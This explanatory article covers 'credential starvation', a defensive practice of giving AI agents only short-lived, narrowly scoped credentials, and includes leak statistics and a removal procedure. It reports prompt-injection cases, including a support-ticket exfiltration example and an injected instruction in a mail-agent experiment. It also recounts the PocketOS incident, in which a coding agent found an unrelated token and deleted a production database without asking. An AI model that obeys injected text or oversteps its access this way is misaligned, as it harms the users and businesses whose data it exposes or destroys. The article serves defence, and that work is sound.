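# Credential starvation: limiting what AI agents can do by withholding standing credentials

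## What credential starvation means

Credential starvation means limiting what an AI agent can do by giving it only the passwords, keys or tokens its current task needs. These stop working when the task ends.

An agent can do harm because somebody has tricked it, because it has made a mistake, because it is pursuing a goal nobody gave it, or because it belongs to an attacker and isn't authorized to be on the system. These cases are hard to tell apart while they are happening. But in all of them the agent mostly depends on other systems accepting its requests, which they do when the requests come with the right credentials. An operator who keeps credentials few and short-lived can therefore limit the damage without first knowing why the agent is doing harm.

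A company might use an agent to answer support tickets. The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent a permanent key to every customer's records. If a ticket contains an instruction to retrieve all customers' addresses and the agent complies, the database will return them because the key permits the request. The key will still work next month, including for anyone who has copied it by then.

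Suppose instead that the agent has no key of its own. When it picks up a ticket, a separate service gives it a token that opens only that ticket and expires after ten minutes. If the same line arrives and the agent follows it again, the database rejects the request. The agent can leak only the ticket it is working on, and the person who planted the line wrote everything in that ticket except any notes the staff have added.

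The second arrangement does little to limit the agent, however, if the old permanent key is still in a configuration file on the machine where the agent runs. An agent that can read files can find the key, and the database will still accept it. The strategy therefore requires both giving the agent little access and removing any other credentials it could find.

"Credential starvation" is a descriptive label without a standard definition. HashiCorp's *With great AI power comes the need for zero trust responsibility* has a similar phrase, "Starving the context window", as a heading. It means removing credentials and other useful details from a company's code so that an attacking model has nothing to use. HashiCorp sells software for that purpose. Security practitioners more often speak of least privilege, just-in-time access and zero standing privilege, which overlap with credential starvation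 but don't match it exactly.

### Agents and their credentials

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that plans and takes actions toward a goal, using tools such as a database query, an email account or a command line. Developers of ordinary software fix in advance which other systems it calls and in what order, whereas an agent chooses these as it runs. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) points out that the same agent with the same task can take different steps on consecutive runs, so nobody can list in advance exactly what access it will need. Many organizations respond by granting enough access to cover everything the agent might do.

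A request must pass both authentication and authorization. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting someone access to certain information. A support agent that asks for every customer's address passes authentication, because it is the company's support agent. Only a narrower authorization, not a stronger login, would keep it from getting the addresses.

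A credential is anything a system accepts as proof that a request is allowed. A password is a secret string that traditionally identifies a person. An API key is a string that one program sends with its requests to another program's interface (its API), and it typically stays valid until someone cancels it. A token is similar, but a service usually issues it for a limited period and can attach a statement of what it permits. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) point out in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post about agents' identities, that an API key does not prove who is using it and tends to open a whole service instead of the part an agent needs.

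Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, much as a train ticket without a name on it does. An outsider got an agent run by the research organization METR to reveal an API key for a model provider. The outsider used the key for about three weeks and consumed credits that METR valued at about $600,000, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

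How useful a credential is to the wrong holder depends on its scope, meaning the actions and resources it permits, and its lifetime, the time from issue to expiry. Expiry is automatic. An operator can also revoke a credential, making it invalid before it expires, but only after someone notices a problem.

Artis illustrates the value of a short lifetime with 100 agents that each finish a task in two minutes but hold tokens valid for fifteen. He calculates that over 1,000 such rounds a day, the tokens stay valid for a total of more than 21,000 hours after the work has ended. That total is too high, because only 720 consecutive two-minute rounds fit in a day. The proportion is right, though. For thirteen of each token's fifteen minutes, the agent no longer needs it but a thief could still use it.

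The support example is a case of prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* lists websites, documents and emails among the places where such text can appear. The agent receives both its operator's instructions and the stranger's email as text, and no known method makes it tell them apart every time. This is why it matters so much what kind of credentials an agent holds. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' keys to hardware, complains that agents today carry broadly scoped bearer secrets behind controls "that the agent itself can be talked out of".

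### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The main idea dates to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They expected this mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but also to leave fewer programs to examine when a question arises about the misuse of a privilege.

They paired this principle with another, which they credited to E. Glaser, that access should be absent by default and that a system should state the conditions for permitting it. They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate access, which someone quickly reports, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow improper access, which may go unnoticed for a long time. Similarly, an agent with too little access visibly fails at its task, but one with too much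 works normally, so the excess can go unnoticed until the agent misuses it.

The 1975 wording refers to the job, but organizations mostly assign access by role. An accountant, for example, has year-round access to everything accountants need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) offers the plausible explanation that no one could redo a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out a set of permissions when someone assigns it. This weakens the old reason for relying on roles, although how well software does this is a separate question.

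Just-in-time access applies least privilege to time: a service issues a credential only when a task needs it. The argument for this is stronger for agents than for people because it is often unclear beforehand which tool or file an agent will need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives this as the reason standing privileges suit agents poorly. An organization reaches zero standing privilege when it uses just-in-time access everywhere and no identity holds permanent access. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), which proposes a framework for governing machine identities, has a somewhat stricter version for agents, in which they never hold a credential at rest.

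These ideas all concern access that somebody decides to grant, but credential starvation also covers credentials that nobody meant to give the agent, such as a key in an old log, a password in a colleague's notes, or an administrator's token left on a shared machine. The agent comes across some of these during ordinary work. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, includes one-time passwords in email among the credentials agents handle, so an agent with access to a mailbox may also have a way into other accounts.

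*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* claims that an agent, however clever, cannot misuse a credential it was never given. This is true if the credential does not exist, and it is the best argument for credential starvation, because the protection does not weaken as agents become more capable. The protection fails if the agent can find an equivalent credential or get one using other credentials it holds or finds, and a more capable agent is presumably better at this. In principle, complete zero standing privilege would solve this problem too, because any old key the agent found would no longer work. Few organizations have achieved that, and NIST notes that just-in-time access and least standing privilege are still far from universal in practice.

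*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

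Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on both its own authority and that of the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which it was using. An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its employer's key is in the same position. SANS, a security training organization, describes enterprise AI agents as the newest confused deputies in the cloud.

Least privilege would have protected the billing records, because the compiler needed to write to only one file but had permission for a whole directory. The compiler could still have been misled, though. As Hardy points out, a user could have named the statistics file instead, and that file needs protection too. His solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and permits access to it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the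 user for the debugging output, so it would never have to look up a file by name. The token for a single support ticket is a partial step toward this. But an agent can still misuse the access its token gives it, for instance by sending a customer a false answer.

### Starving a deployed agent and starving an intruder

People who recommend withholding credentials have two different situations in mind. In one, an organization runs the agent itself and wants the work done. It knows the task, or at least that there is one, and can issue access to match. Artis promotes a scheme of his own that works this way. The orchestrator, a program that starts agents and assigns them tasks, asks a credential broker (a separate service that issues credentials on request) for the access a new agent needs. The broker checks the request against the maximum access allowed for the application, then issues a token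 for that task with a default lifetime of five minutes. The agent can renew the token a limited number of times but can never widen its access. If the organization is too strict, the task fails, so there is always some pressure to allow more.

In the other situation, the agent is an intruder. It has no legitimate task and should get no credentials, but the defender does not know when or on which machine it will appear. The defender therefore has to remove credentials from everywhere, including places where other programs have good reason to keep them. HashiCorp reasons that an attacking agent "is ultimately bound by the context it can discover". In HashiCorp's example, the agent starts with a cloud access key in a public code repository and reaches database credentials within eighteen minutes.

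HashiCorp cites no incident for that timeline, but Google's threat analysts have since reported an attack of comparable speed. According to Biometric Update, the analysts observed an attacker use a group of AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft that took thousands of credentials in under six hours. They also found more than 23,800 stolen secrets on a different attacker's server.

Such speed also weakens one benefit of short credential lifetimes. HashiCorp expects a temporary credential to have expired by the time an intruder tries to use it. That was reasonable for human attackers who waited until the next day to use what they had stolen. An agent can try a token within seconds of finding it and then use its full scope until it expires. Against a fast intruder, a ten-minute token helps mainly because its scope is narrow and because it is useless to anyone who buys it later.

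A deployed agent that follows an injected instruction or pursues a goal of its own will look for credentials in the same places an intruder would, and it is already running inside the organization's systems. An organization that issues carefully limited tokens to its own agents therefore still has to remove old keys those agents could find.

### What NIST and OWASP advise

Official advice has moved toward this position, mostly by repeating old rules more urgently. Giving an agent one's own passwords or other personal credentials has quickly become a common way to set it up, but NIST tells people not to do this. When an agent logs in as its user, the records no longer show which of them did what, and a business dealing with the agent may be unable to tell it from the person. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system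 that operates it. They also object to running an agent under someone's local account, where it can impersonate that person and has broad access.

In the post, NIST also advises against long-lived keys and observes that short-lived agents are common but short-lived credentials are not. It recommends tightly limited permissions. It comes close to the second half of credential starvation when it warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may find "orphaned credentials" and use them to gain more access. To prevent this, it recommends managing credentials properly across the whole enterprise, beyond those the agent receives. NIST does not consider human approval a solution either, because people who face too many requests start to click "allow" without reading. The blog post is nonbinding guidance, based partly on public comments to a NIST project that is still under way.

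OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks. OWASP (2025) introduced its list for agents in December of that year. The third entry, "Identity and Privilege Abuse", covers leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security vendor Aikido, lists short-lived credentials, permissions for one task, a separate identity for each agent and a policy check on every action as countermeasures. OWASP also added a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Unlike least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, least agency limits what it may decide for itself.

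In September 2026 OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its broader list, which covers applications built on language models. Prompt injection is still first, and excessive agency, giving a model more power to act than it should have, is third. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity backs the project and sells agent security, said this was the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data, and that expert judgment and the data agreed most clearly on excessive agency. He advised limiting, before an agent acts, what it can reach if it is fooled. OWASP also took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend its guidance to enforcement while an agent is running.

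## How the credentials an agent can reach limit the damage

To limit an agent's access, an operator first has to work out how much access it has. A list of the credentials issued to the agent is not enough, because one credential can lead to others. For example, a key that gives access to a company's code may also give access to a file where an engineer once saved a database password. The agent's reach is everything it can do with the credentials it holds or can find, including those it gets by using other credentials.

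### Calculating reach

The calculation starts from the credentials the agent can read, whether or not anyone meant it to have them:

1. List every credential the agent can read.
2. Work out every action that the credentials on the list permit.
3. Add every credential that those actions reveal or create.
4. If step 3 added anything new, go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

In set notation, let S be the set of credentials the agent can read at the start, P(k) the set of actions that credential k permits, and R(a) the set of credentials that action a reveals. Then:

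K₀ = S

Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ ∪ ⋃ R(a), for every action a in P(k) and every credential k in Kₙ

The process stops when a round adds no new credentials. Mathematicians call the final set, K, the closure of S, because no credential in it leads to one outside it. The agent's reach is the union of P(k) for every k in K. If there are N credentials, the process stops within N rounds, since every round but the last adds at least one. This version applies when each action needs only one credential. An action that needs two, such as a password and a one-time code, counts only when both are in the set.

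Suppose an agent has key A, which reads a repository, the place where a company stores a program's code. Someone has left key B in the repository. B runs a pipeline, an automated process that tests and releases the code, and the pipeline can read key C, which opens the customer database. The agent can therefore use A to reach B, and B to reach C. If an engineer cancels B and removes it from the repository, the agent can reach only A. C still works, but the agent has no way to get it. In July 2026, an intruder followed a chain of this kind at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

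Now suppose the engineer leaves B where it is and cuts A's lifetime from 90 days to fifteen minutes. An agent that can read the repository and run the pipeline within two minutes still gets all three credentials, and B and C keep working after A expires.

Removing one credential does less when the agent starts with several. *Remove standing access before AI agents exploit it* (Ramnath, 2026) describes a coding agent with write access to a repository, a token for the pipeline and keys for the systems that run the company's software. Ramnath counts three independent routes to further systems, so canceling the pipeline token would leave two open. He was writing for 1Password, which sells a credential broker, but the point follows from the count of routes, since removing one credential cuts off only what the agent cannot reach another way.

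Step 3 is the difficult part in practice because a permission's name may not show which credentials it exposes. KodeKloud's *Least Privilege for AI Agents, Securing kubectl, Terraform, and Cloud CLIs* gives examples from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines. Permission to read "secrets" gives access to every credential in that part of the system, including any cloud keys, though it can look like permission to read configuration. Permission to start a program also looks routine, but whoever has it can attach another account's token to the program. An operator who counted each of these as a single permission would badly underestimate the agent's reach.

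The idea is older than AI agents. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions, which cover what it can do directly, from its authority, which includes effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice can read a password file and Bob cannot, but Bob still learns its contents if Alice sends him copies. Similarly, an agent that can run the pipeline may never see key C, but the pipeline can use C for it, so the operator has to count the pipeline's access as the agent's.

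They also explain that such a calculation can reliably show what an agent can't reach, but only what it might reach, because it assumes the worst about every program involved. A database outside an agent's calculated reach is safe from stolen credentials, provided the operator's map of permissions is complete. A single forgotten copy of a key invalidates that result. The calculation may also never finish if some actions create new accounts or change the rules for granting access, because the list can then grow without limit. Miller and Shapiro note that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules for which no general method can settle who might eventually gain access. An operator can avoid the problem by treating a credential that can change permissions as if it permitted everything, though this somewhat exaggerates what the agent can reach.

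Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, applied similar reasoning to people's accounts on a company network. They describe an "identity snowball attack", in which an intruder takes over one computer and uses the accounts of everyone logged in there to attack other computers. Their software analyzes these connections as a graph and looks for the changes that would do most to break them up, much as removing B does in the example. Security practitioners often call the potential extent of such an attack its blast radius. *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorization problems in AI agents, records a graph-theory definition similar to that of reach: all the resources a subject can access within a graph of permissions.

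### Permission-hours

Reach describes what an agent can do, but not for how long. A simple way to include time is to multiply the number of permissions by the number of hours they are valid. The result, in permission-hours, is an illustration rather than a standard measure.

A 90-day key with 40 permissions gives 40 × 90 × 24 = 86,400 permission-hours. Suppose that the agent instead does twenty tasks a day and gets a fifteen-minute token with 3 permissions for each. Over the same 90 days this gives 20 × 0.25 × 3 × 90 = 1,350, which is 64 times fewer. Changing only the scope or only the lifetime gives the other two totals:

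| | Valid for the full 90 days | Valid for twenty 15-minute tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 permissions | 86,400 | 18,000 |
| 3 permissions | 6,480 | 1,350 |

Most of the reduction comes from narrower scope. Cutting permissions from 40 to 3 divides the total by about 13, while the shorter lifetime divides it by only 4.8, because twenty fifteen-minute tokens still add up to five hours a day. The shorter lifetime also doesn't help if the agent goes wrong during a task, while its token is still valid.

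*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related measure that counts only the permissions an agent has but does not need at each step. In their example, an agent reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message. If it has all three permissions throughout, it has two too many at every step, for a total of six. If it gets each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires at the end of its step, the total is zero. A variant weights each permission by risk and multiplies by time, which is close to a weighted count of permission-hours.

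The same researchers tested whether leftover permissions matter once an agent follows an injected instruction. They gave a small language model, Qwen2 7B, a simulated task that required it to read, draft, send and archive mail. After it sent the approved message, the model received a delivery receipt containing a request to send a second message to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine runs in which the permission to send was still active, and in none of the three in which the permission had expired after the first message. The model completed the required steps every time.

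This shows that expiry can stop an action the agent has already chosen, but the test conditions were favorable. Yu and colleagues told the system in advance which permission each step needed, which a real operator can't do for an agent that picks its own steps. They also timed the injection to arrive just after the permission had expired. If the receipt had come before the approved message, the agent would still have had permission to send mail to anyone.

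Permission-hours also don't account for how harmful each permission is. An hour of access to read a calendar counts the same as an hour of access to delete a database. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* partly corrects for this by giving each of fifteen permissions a weight from one to three. Limiting agents to what their department needs removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure in an invented company, and choosing permissions for each task as well raised the reduction to 84.4%. These percentages include permissions the system removed by mistake, so they overstate the useful reduction. Three is also a low maximum weight for a permission that could destroy a business.

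The measure also doesn't account for speed. It treats an hour of access as 60 times as bad as a minute, but an agent may need only seconds to do all its damage. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's production database in nine seconds. Nine seconds with one permission is 0.0025 permission-hours.

### The PocketOS deletion

The company was PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms and similar businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, April 24, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and, without asking anyone, tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of data storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the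 next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent needed a credential to do that, and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses people use to reach a service, but Railway accepted it for every kind of request, including deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. According to Crane, the backups were deleted too because Railway stored them on the same volume.

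The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses using PocketOS had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab, writing on behalf of Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company recovered all the data. He explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the agent's request had made PocketOS's backups appear unavailable. Crane later confirmed the recovery, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*.

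When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused that behavior. The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requests them. Crane writes that the rule matched both Cursor's published instructions and his project's own rules. The agent had this rule in its context when it deleted the volume.

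In the reach calculation, the domain token was in the starting set, S, and it already permitted the deletion. The agent did not need to follow a chain, though it probably could have. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation, customers can use the interface to manage stored variables, where developers often keep passwords, and to reset database passwords. A token for the whole account would therefore have let the agent reach the database's own credentials too.

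Removing the token from the machine would have prevented the deletion, unless the agent had found another credential with the same access. It might have found one, because Railway's command-line tool stores a login session on the user's machine. Deleting the token after each use would have been inconvenient for Crane, but he could have done it without any change by Railway.

A short lifetime would probably have worked too, although it did not help with key A in the earlier example. Unlike key A, the domain token was left over from other work, and KodeKloud reports that it was months old. If it had expired an hour after Crane created it, Railway would have rejected the agent's request. A one-hour lifetime would not have helped if the token had been created for the agent that afternoon.

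It is harder to tell whether a narrower scope would have helped, and the two companies disagree about whether Railway offered one. Crane complains that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower types existed and that this token had the broadest one, although he admits that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Railway's documentation suggests that each is partly right. Customers can limit a token to one workspace, or to one environment within a project, but the documentation lists no token limited to particular actions, such as managing domains. A token for staging alone would probably have saved the database, as long as staging did not share the production volume. But if Crane needed the token for his live service's domains, it had to cover production, and unless it could be limited to changing domains, it could presumably still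 have deleted the production volume.

Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested through its API took effect at once. After the incident, Railway applied the same delay to the API. The delay would have spared PocketOS most of the disruption, whichever token the agent had found, and it is a sensible protection wherever an agent can delete things. It doesn't help if an agent copies customer records and sends them to someone, because that can't be undone.

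### Testing the case for withholding credentials

People who recommend withholding credentials argue that it works even if the model ignores instructions, because servers enforce it. PocketOS is good evidence that instructions are not enough. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) provides more, from a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the 11 agents chose a tool with more access than the task required in more than 30% of cases, when a more limited one would have worked. This tendency matters much less if the more powerful tool is unavailable.

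But a server enforces only the limits that someone has set. Railway's server accepted the domain token and deleted the database because no limit prevented it. Most limits appear to be loose. The same paper cites one vendor's finding that identities in cloud systems used just 1% of their permissions, and another analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site that hosts code, had more access than they needed. Limits can also be too loose when a model decides what each task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* acknowledges that its permission-setting model will grant too much if an attacker has tampered with the task description. An agent that exploits a flaw in the server's software may avoid the limits altogether.

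A server rejects requests that lack a valid credential, whatever the agent's motive. An expired token would have stopped both the PocketOS agent, which was trying to finish its task and had not been tricked, and the model in the mail experiment, which was following a stranger's instruction.

An agent's motive affects how much of its reach it uses. The PocketOS agent looked for one token and stopped after deleting the volume. An agent trying to gain as much access as possible would continue through every round of the calculation. The operator therefore has to plan for the agent's full reach, even if most agents use only a fraction of it.

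Doing this for one agent at a time may not be enough. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that permissions can look reasonable for each of several agents and still add up to too much when the agents interact. For example, one agent might be able to read customer records but not send anything outside the company, while another can send email but not read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but the first could pass them to the second, which could email them out. An operator who cannot rule this out should treat the agents' credentials as one set when calculating their reach, then check which combinations of actions would be harmful.

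The last argument for withholding credentials is that it does not depend on anyone noticing the harm in time. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had taken nine seconds, so revoking the token then would also have been too late. Revocation may not take effect immediately either, because tokens an application already has can remain valid for up to an hour after a Railway customer withdraws the application's access.

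However, someone has to notice the credential before an agent uses it. Crane writes that he would never have stored the domain token if he had known what it permitted. Nobody at PocketOS was likely to look for a dangerous token in a file about something else, and the token had caused no trouble until that Friday. Automatic expiry would make such oversights less serious.

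## Finding and removing credentials left within reach

An agent that is blocked may look for another credential, as the PocketOS agent did, and intruders routinely look for more. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that used AI tools already installed on a victim's machine to search for more secrets.

### Where credentials accumulate

Most stray credentials are left within easy reach for convenience, such as when a program needs a password to start or a colleague needs one to fix something. The table covers seven common places, starting with environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from the operating system when it starts. A cloud metadata service gives programs on a rented machine information about that machine and can supply them with temporary credentials. A workload identity is based on what a running program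 is and where it runs, so the program has no secret to store.

| Place | Who can read it | Are reads logged? | What to use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | The program, anything it starts, and often other programs under the same account | Rarely | A workload identity, or a broker that keeps the credential elsewhere |
| Configuration files | Any person or program with access to the file | Rarely | A workload identity, or a secret store that the program consults when it needs the value |
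| Repositories and their history | Everyone with access, and everyone who has kept a copy | Sometimes for downloads, but not for reads of a copy | A secret store, plus a check that blocks new secrets |
| Logs | Everyone who can search them, which may include support staff and vendors | Sometimes | Software that strips out credentials before writing the log |
| Developers' machines | Most programs the developer runs, including coding agents | Rarely | Short login sessions, and a separate account for the agent |
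| Cloud metadata services | Any program on the machine that can connect to the service | Usually only the later use of the credential | A narrowly limited identity for the machine, and a block on programs that don't need the service |
| Shared secret stores | Every identity with permission to read the entry | Usually, though some operators must turn logging on | Separate entries and permissions for each agent, or a broker |

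Many people now write tool keys directly into the configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 distinct secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked when the company checked. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, partly blames official setup guides that show users how to put keys in these files. The file is often on the machine where the agent runs, so the agent may be able to read keys that only its tools need.

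Credentials can become public even when they are kept out of the code, in environment variables. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 10 million websites, found 1,748 working credentials. One cause was build software that copied values meant for a server into files that every visitor's browser downloads.

Repositories keep earlier versions of their files, so a key that a developer deleted last year is usually still in the history. People are also less careful when a repository is private. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones, though the internal ones presumably belonged to its customers and may not be typical. Of the incidents it recorded in 2025, 28% were entirely outside code, in chat and task-tracking tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys while fixing urgent problems. An agent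 that summarizes a team's messages can read those keys.

The best evidence about credentials on developers' machines comes from Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through packages of reusable code and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analyzed data taken from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid. Each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would leave about seven. However, 59% of the machines were running automated pipelines, so the figures do not describe a typical laptop.

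Credentials from a metadata service typically expire within hours. But the service issues new ones whenever a program requests them, so any program that can connect to it has standing access in practice.

Secret stores are the best of the seven because an operator can see who read an entry and withdraw it in one place. But they also concentrate the risk. One store involved in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 held 136 keys.

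### How many leak and how long they keep working

GitGuardian scans public commits on GitHub (a commit is a saved set of changes to code) and found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of public commits grew by 42.7%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%, and developers were if anything slightly more careful. Secrets for AI services grew by 81%, to about 1.28 million. That is faster than commits grew, which suggests that new services bring new keys. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) likewise lists keys for Amazon Bedrock and Google's Gemini, two ways of using AI models, as new classes of long-lived credentials.

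GitGuardian also compared public commits that listed Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as a co-author with public commits in general. Over the year, 3.2% of the Claude Code commits contained a secret, against 1.5% overall. The difference doesn't necessarily show carelessness, because from April the Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines, so the rate per line may have been similar. By December, the Claude Code commits leaked 13 secrets per 1,000, the same rate as commits by people alone. The yearly figure is also doubtful, because 3.2% is 32 commits in 1,000, while GitGuardian reports 31 secrets per 1,000 commits for the worst month.

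Leaked credentials tend to keep working. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% were still valid in January 2026.

*768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (Truffle Security, 2026) reports a similar result for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Between August 2022 and August 2026, the company collected 64,024 public keys that worked when it found them. On August 10, 2026, it retested the 10,616 for which it had complete credentials, and 88% still worked. Of these, 768 gave full control of a company's account. They included 526 root keys, which permit everything and which the owner cannot restrict. Half of the keys whose creation date Truffle Security could read were more than five years old.

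Truffle Security published the study to coincide with the launch of a product that analyzes leaked AWS keys. It linked only 817 working keys to businesses, and 768 of them (94%) had full control. The count is useful, but the percentage is misleading because Truffle often needed broad permissions to look up an account's owner, so a narrowly limited company key was more likely to go unidentified. Most of the accounts also seem to be abandoned experiments. Where Truffle could read the spending for July, the median was three cents, which gives an owner little reason to go back and cancel anything.

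Credentials held by agents can be just as neglected. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* reports that 65.4% of agentic chatbots, its term for chat assistants that users have connected to company systems, had never been used but still had live access. For 51% of their actions in outside systems, the chatbots used hard-coded credentials, which are keys written into their settings, instead of OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without sharing a password. Token Security sells software for managing agents' access, took the data from its customers' systems and gives no sample size, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

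Its chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, offers a plausible explanation in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. Business users build many of these chatbots, often know only passwords and API keys, and find that pasting in a key is the fastest way to get a demo working. When they lose interest, nobody reviews the access. More than a quarter of the chatbots were open to everyone in the organization, and anyone who can use such a chatbot can use its credentials.

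### How quickly other people use them

Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University measured how quickly people try to use exposed keys by planting decoys in 300 Docker images, which are packaged copies of software, and publishing the images without advertising them. Somebody tried the AWS keys in the first 100 images after a median of 51 seconds, and had tried all of them within fifteen minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026), by a security researcher who runs decoy servers, describes an operator who stole 53 decoy AWS credentials and tried to use each one within ten seconds of stealing it.

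The decoy keys for AI services followed a different pattern. Bots tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication and then mostly left them alone for weeks, until somebody emptied one account in less than a day. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect that the keys were for sale in the meantime, so someone may already have a leaked key that appears unused. The researchers had also restricted the permissions of some AI keys, and nobody used those to run a model, which is good evidence for limiting a key's permissions.

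Google's report of September 8, 2026, covered that day in SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), describes what attackers do with larger collections of credentials. In the six-hour campaign mentioned earlier, the attacker ran the agents from inside the victim's cloud, so their requests came from legitimate addresses. The agents fixed technical problems without help. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the separate server with 23,800 stolen secrets had a dashboard where its operators could sort the secrets and check which ones worked. Biometric Update adds that such operators now also search the configuration files of AI development tools, and that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during the year.

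These measurements mostly cover credentials that strangers could reach over the internet. An agent working on a machine may need only one command to read a key in a private file there, even though bots scanning public sites will not find it.

### The removal procedure

Removing a credential takes six steps:

1. Make an inventory. Search all the places in the table, along with chat and ticket systems, and record every copy. Scanning source code is not enough. Demir and colleagues found that 62% of the exposures in websites' JavaScript existed only in the finished files that build software produces.
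2. Test whether each item is a live credential, using a harmless request such as asking the service whose key it is. Most items will turn out to be nothing. In a sample of 1,100 scanner results from Docker images, *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) identified 1,097 as not being credentials at all. If no test is available, treat the item as live. GitGuardian has no automatic test for 46% of the secrets it rates as critical.
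3. Find the owner and everything that depends on the credential. The issuing service's logs may show which programs have used it recently.
4. Replace it. Give each dependent program its own access, preferably through a workload identity or a short-lived token, and switch it over while the old credential still works.
5. Revoke the old credential at the service that issued it.
6. Confirm that the old credential fails and that nothing broke. Keep watching long enough to include jobs that run only once a month.

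The third step is probably where most attempts stall. GitGuardian points out that teams copy one credential into build systems, several repositories and other companies' tools, then leave it alone because they fear an outage. The unused chatbots in Token Security's data are an easy place to start, since nobody is likely to miss them.

Revocation can also take longer than it appears to. In ten trials by the security vendor Aikido, deleted Google API keys kept working for eight to 23 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Experts find Google API keys are still usable*. Google regards the delay as a known property of its system and does not plan to fix it. AWS automatically restricts some keys that it detects in public, without revoking them. Truffle Security found this restriction on 12% of the working user keys it examined. The restriction still permits seriously damaging actions, according to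 The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*.

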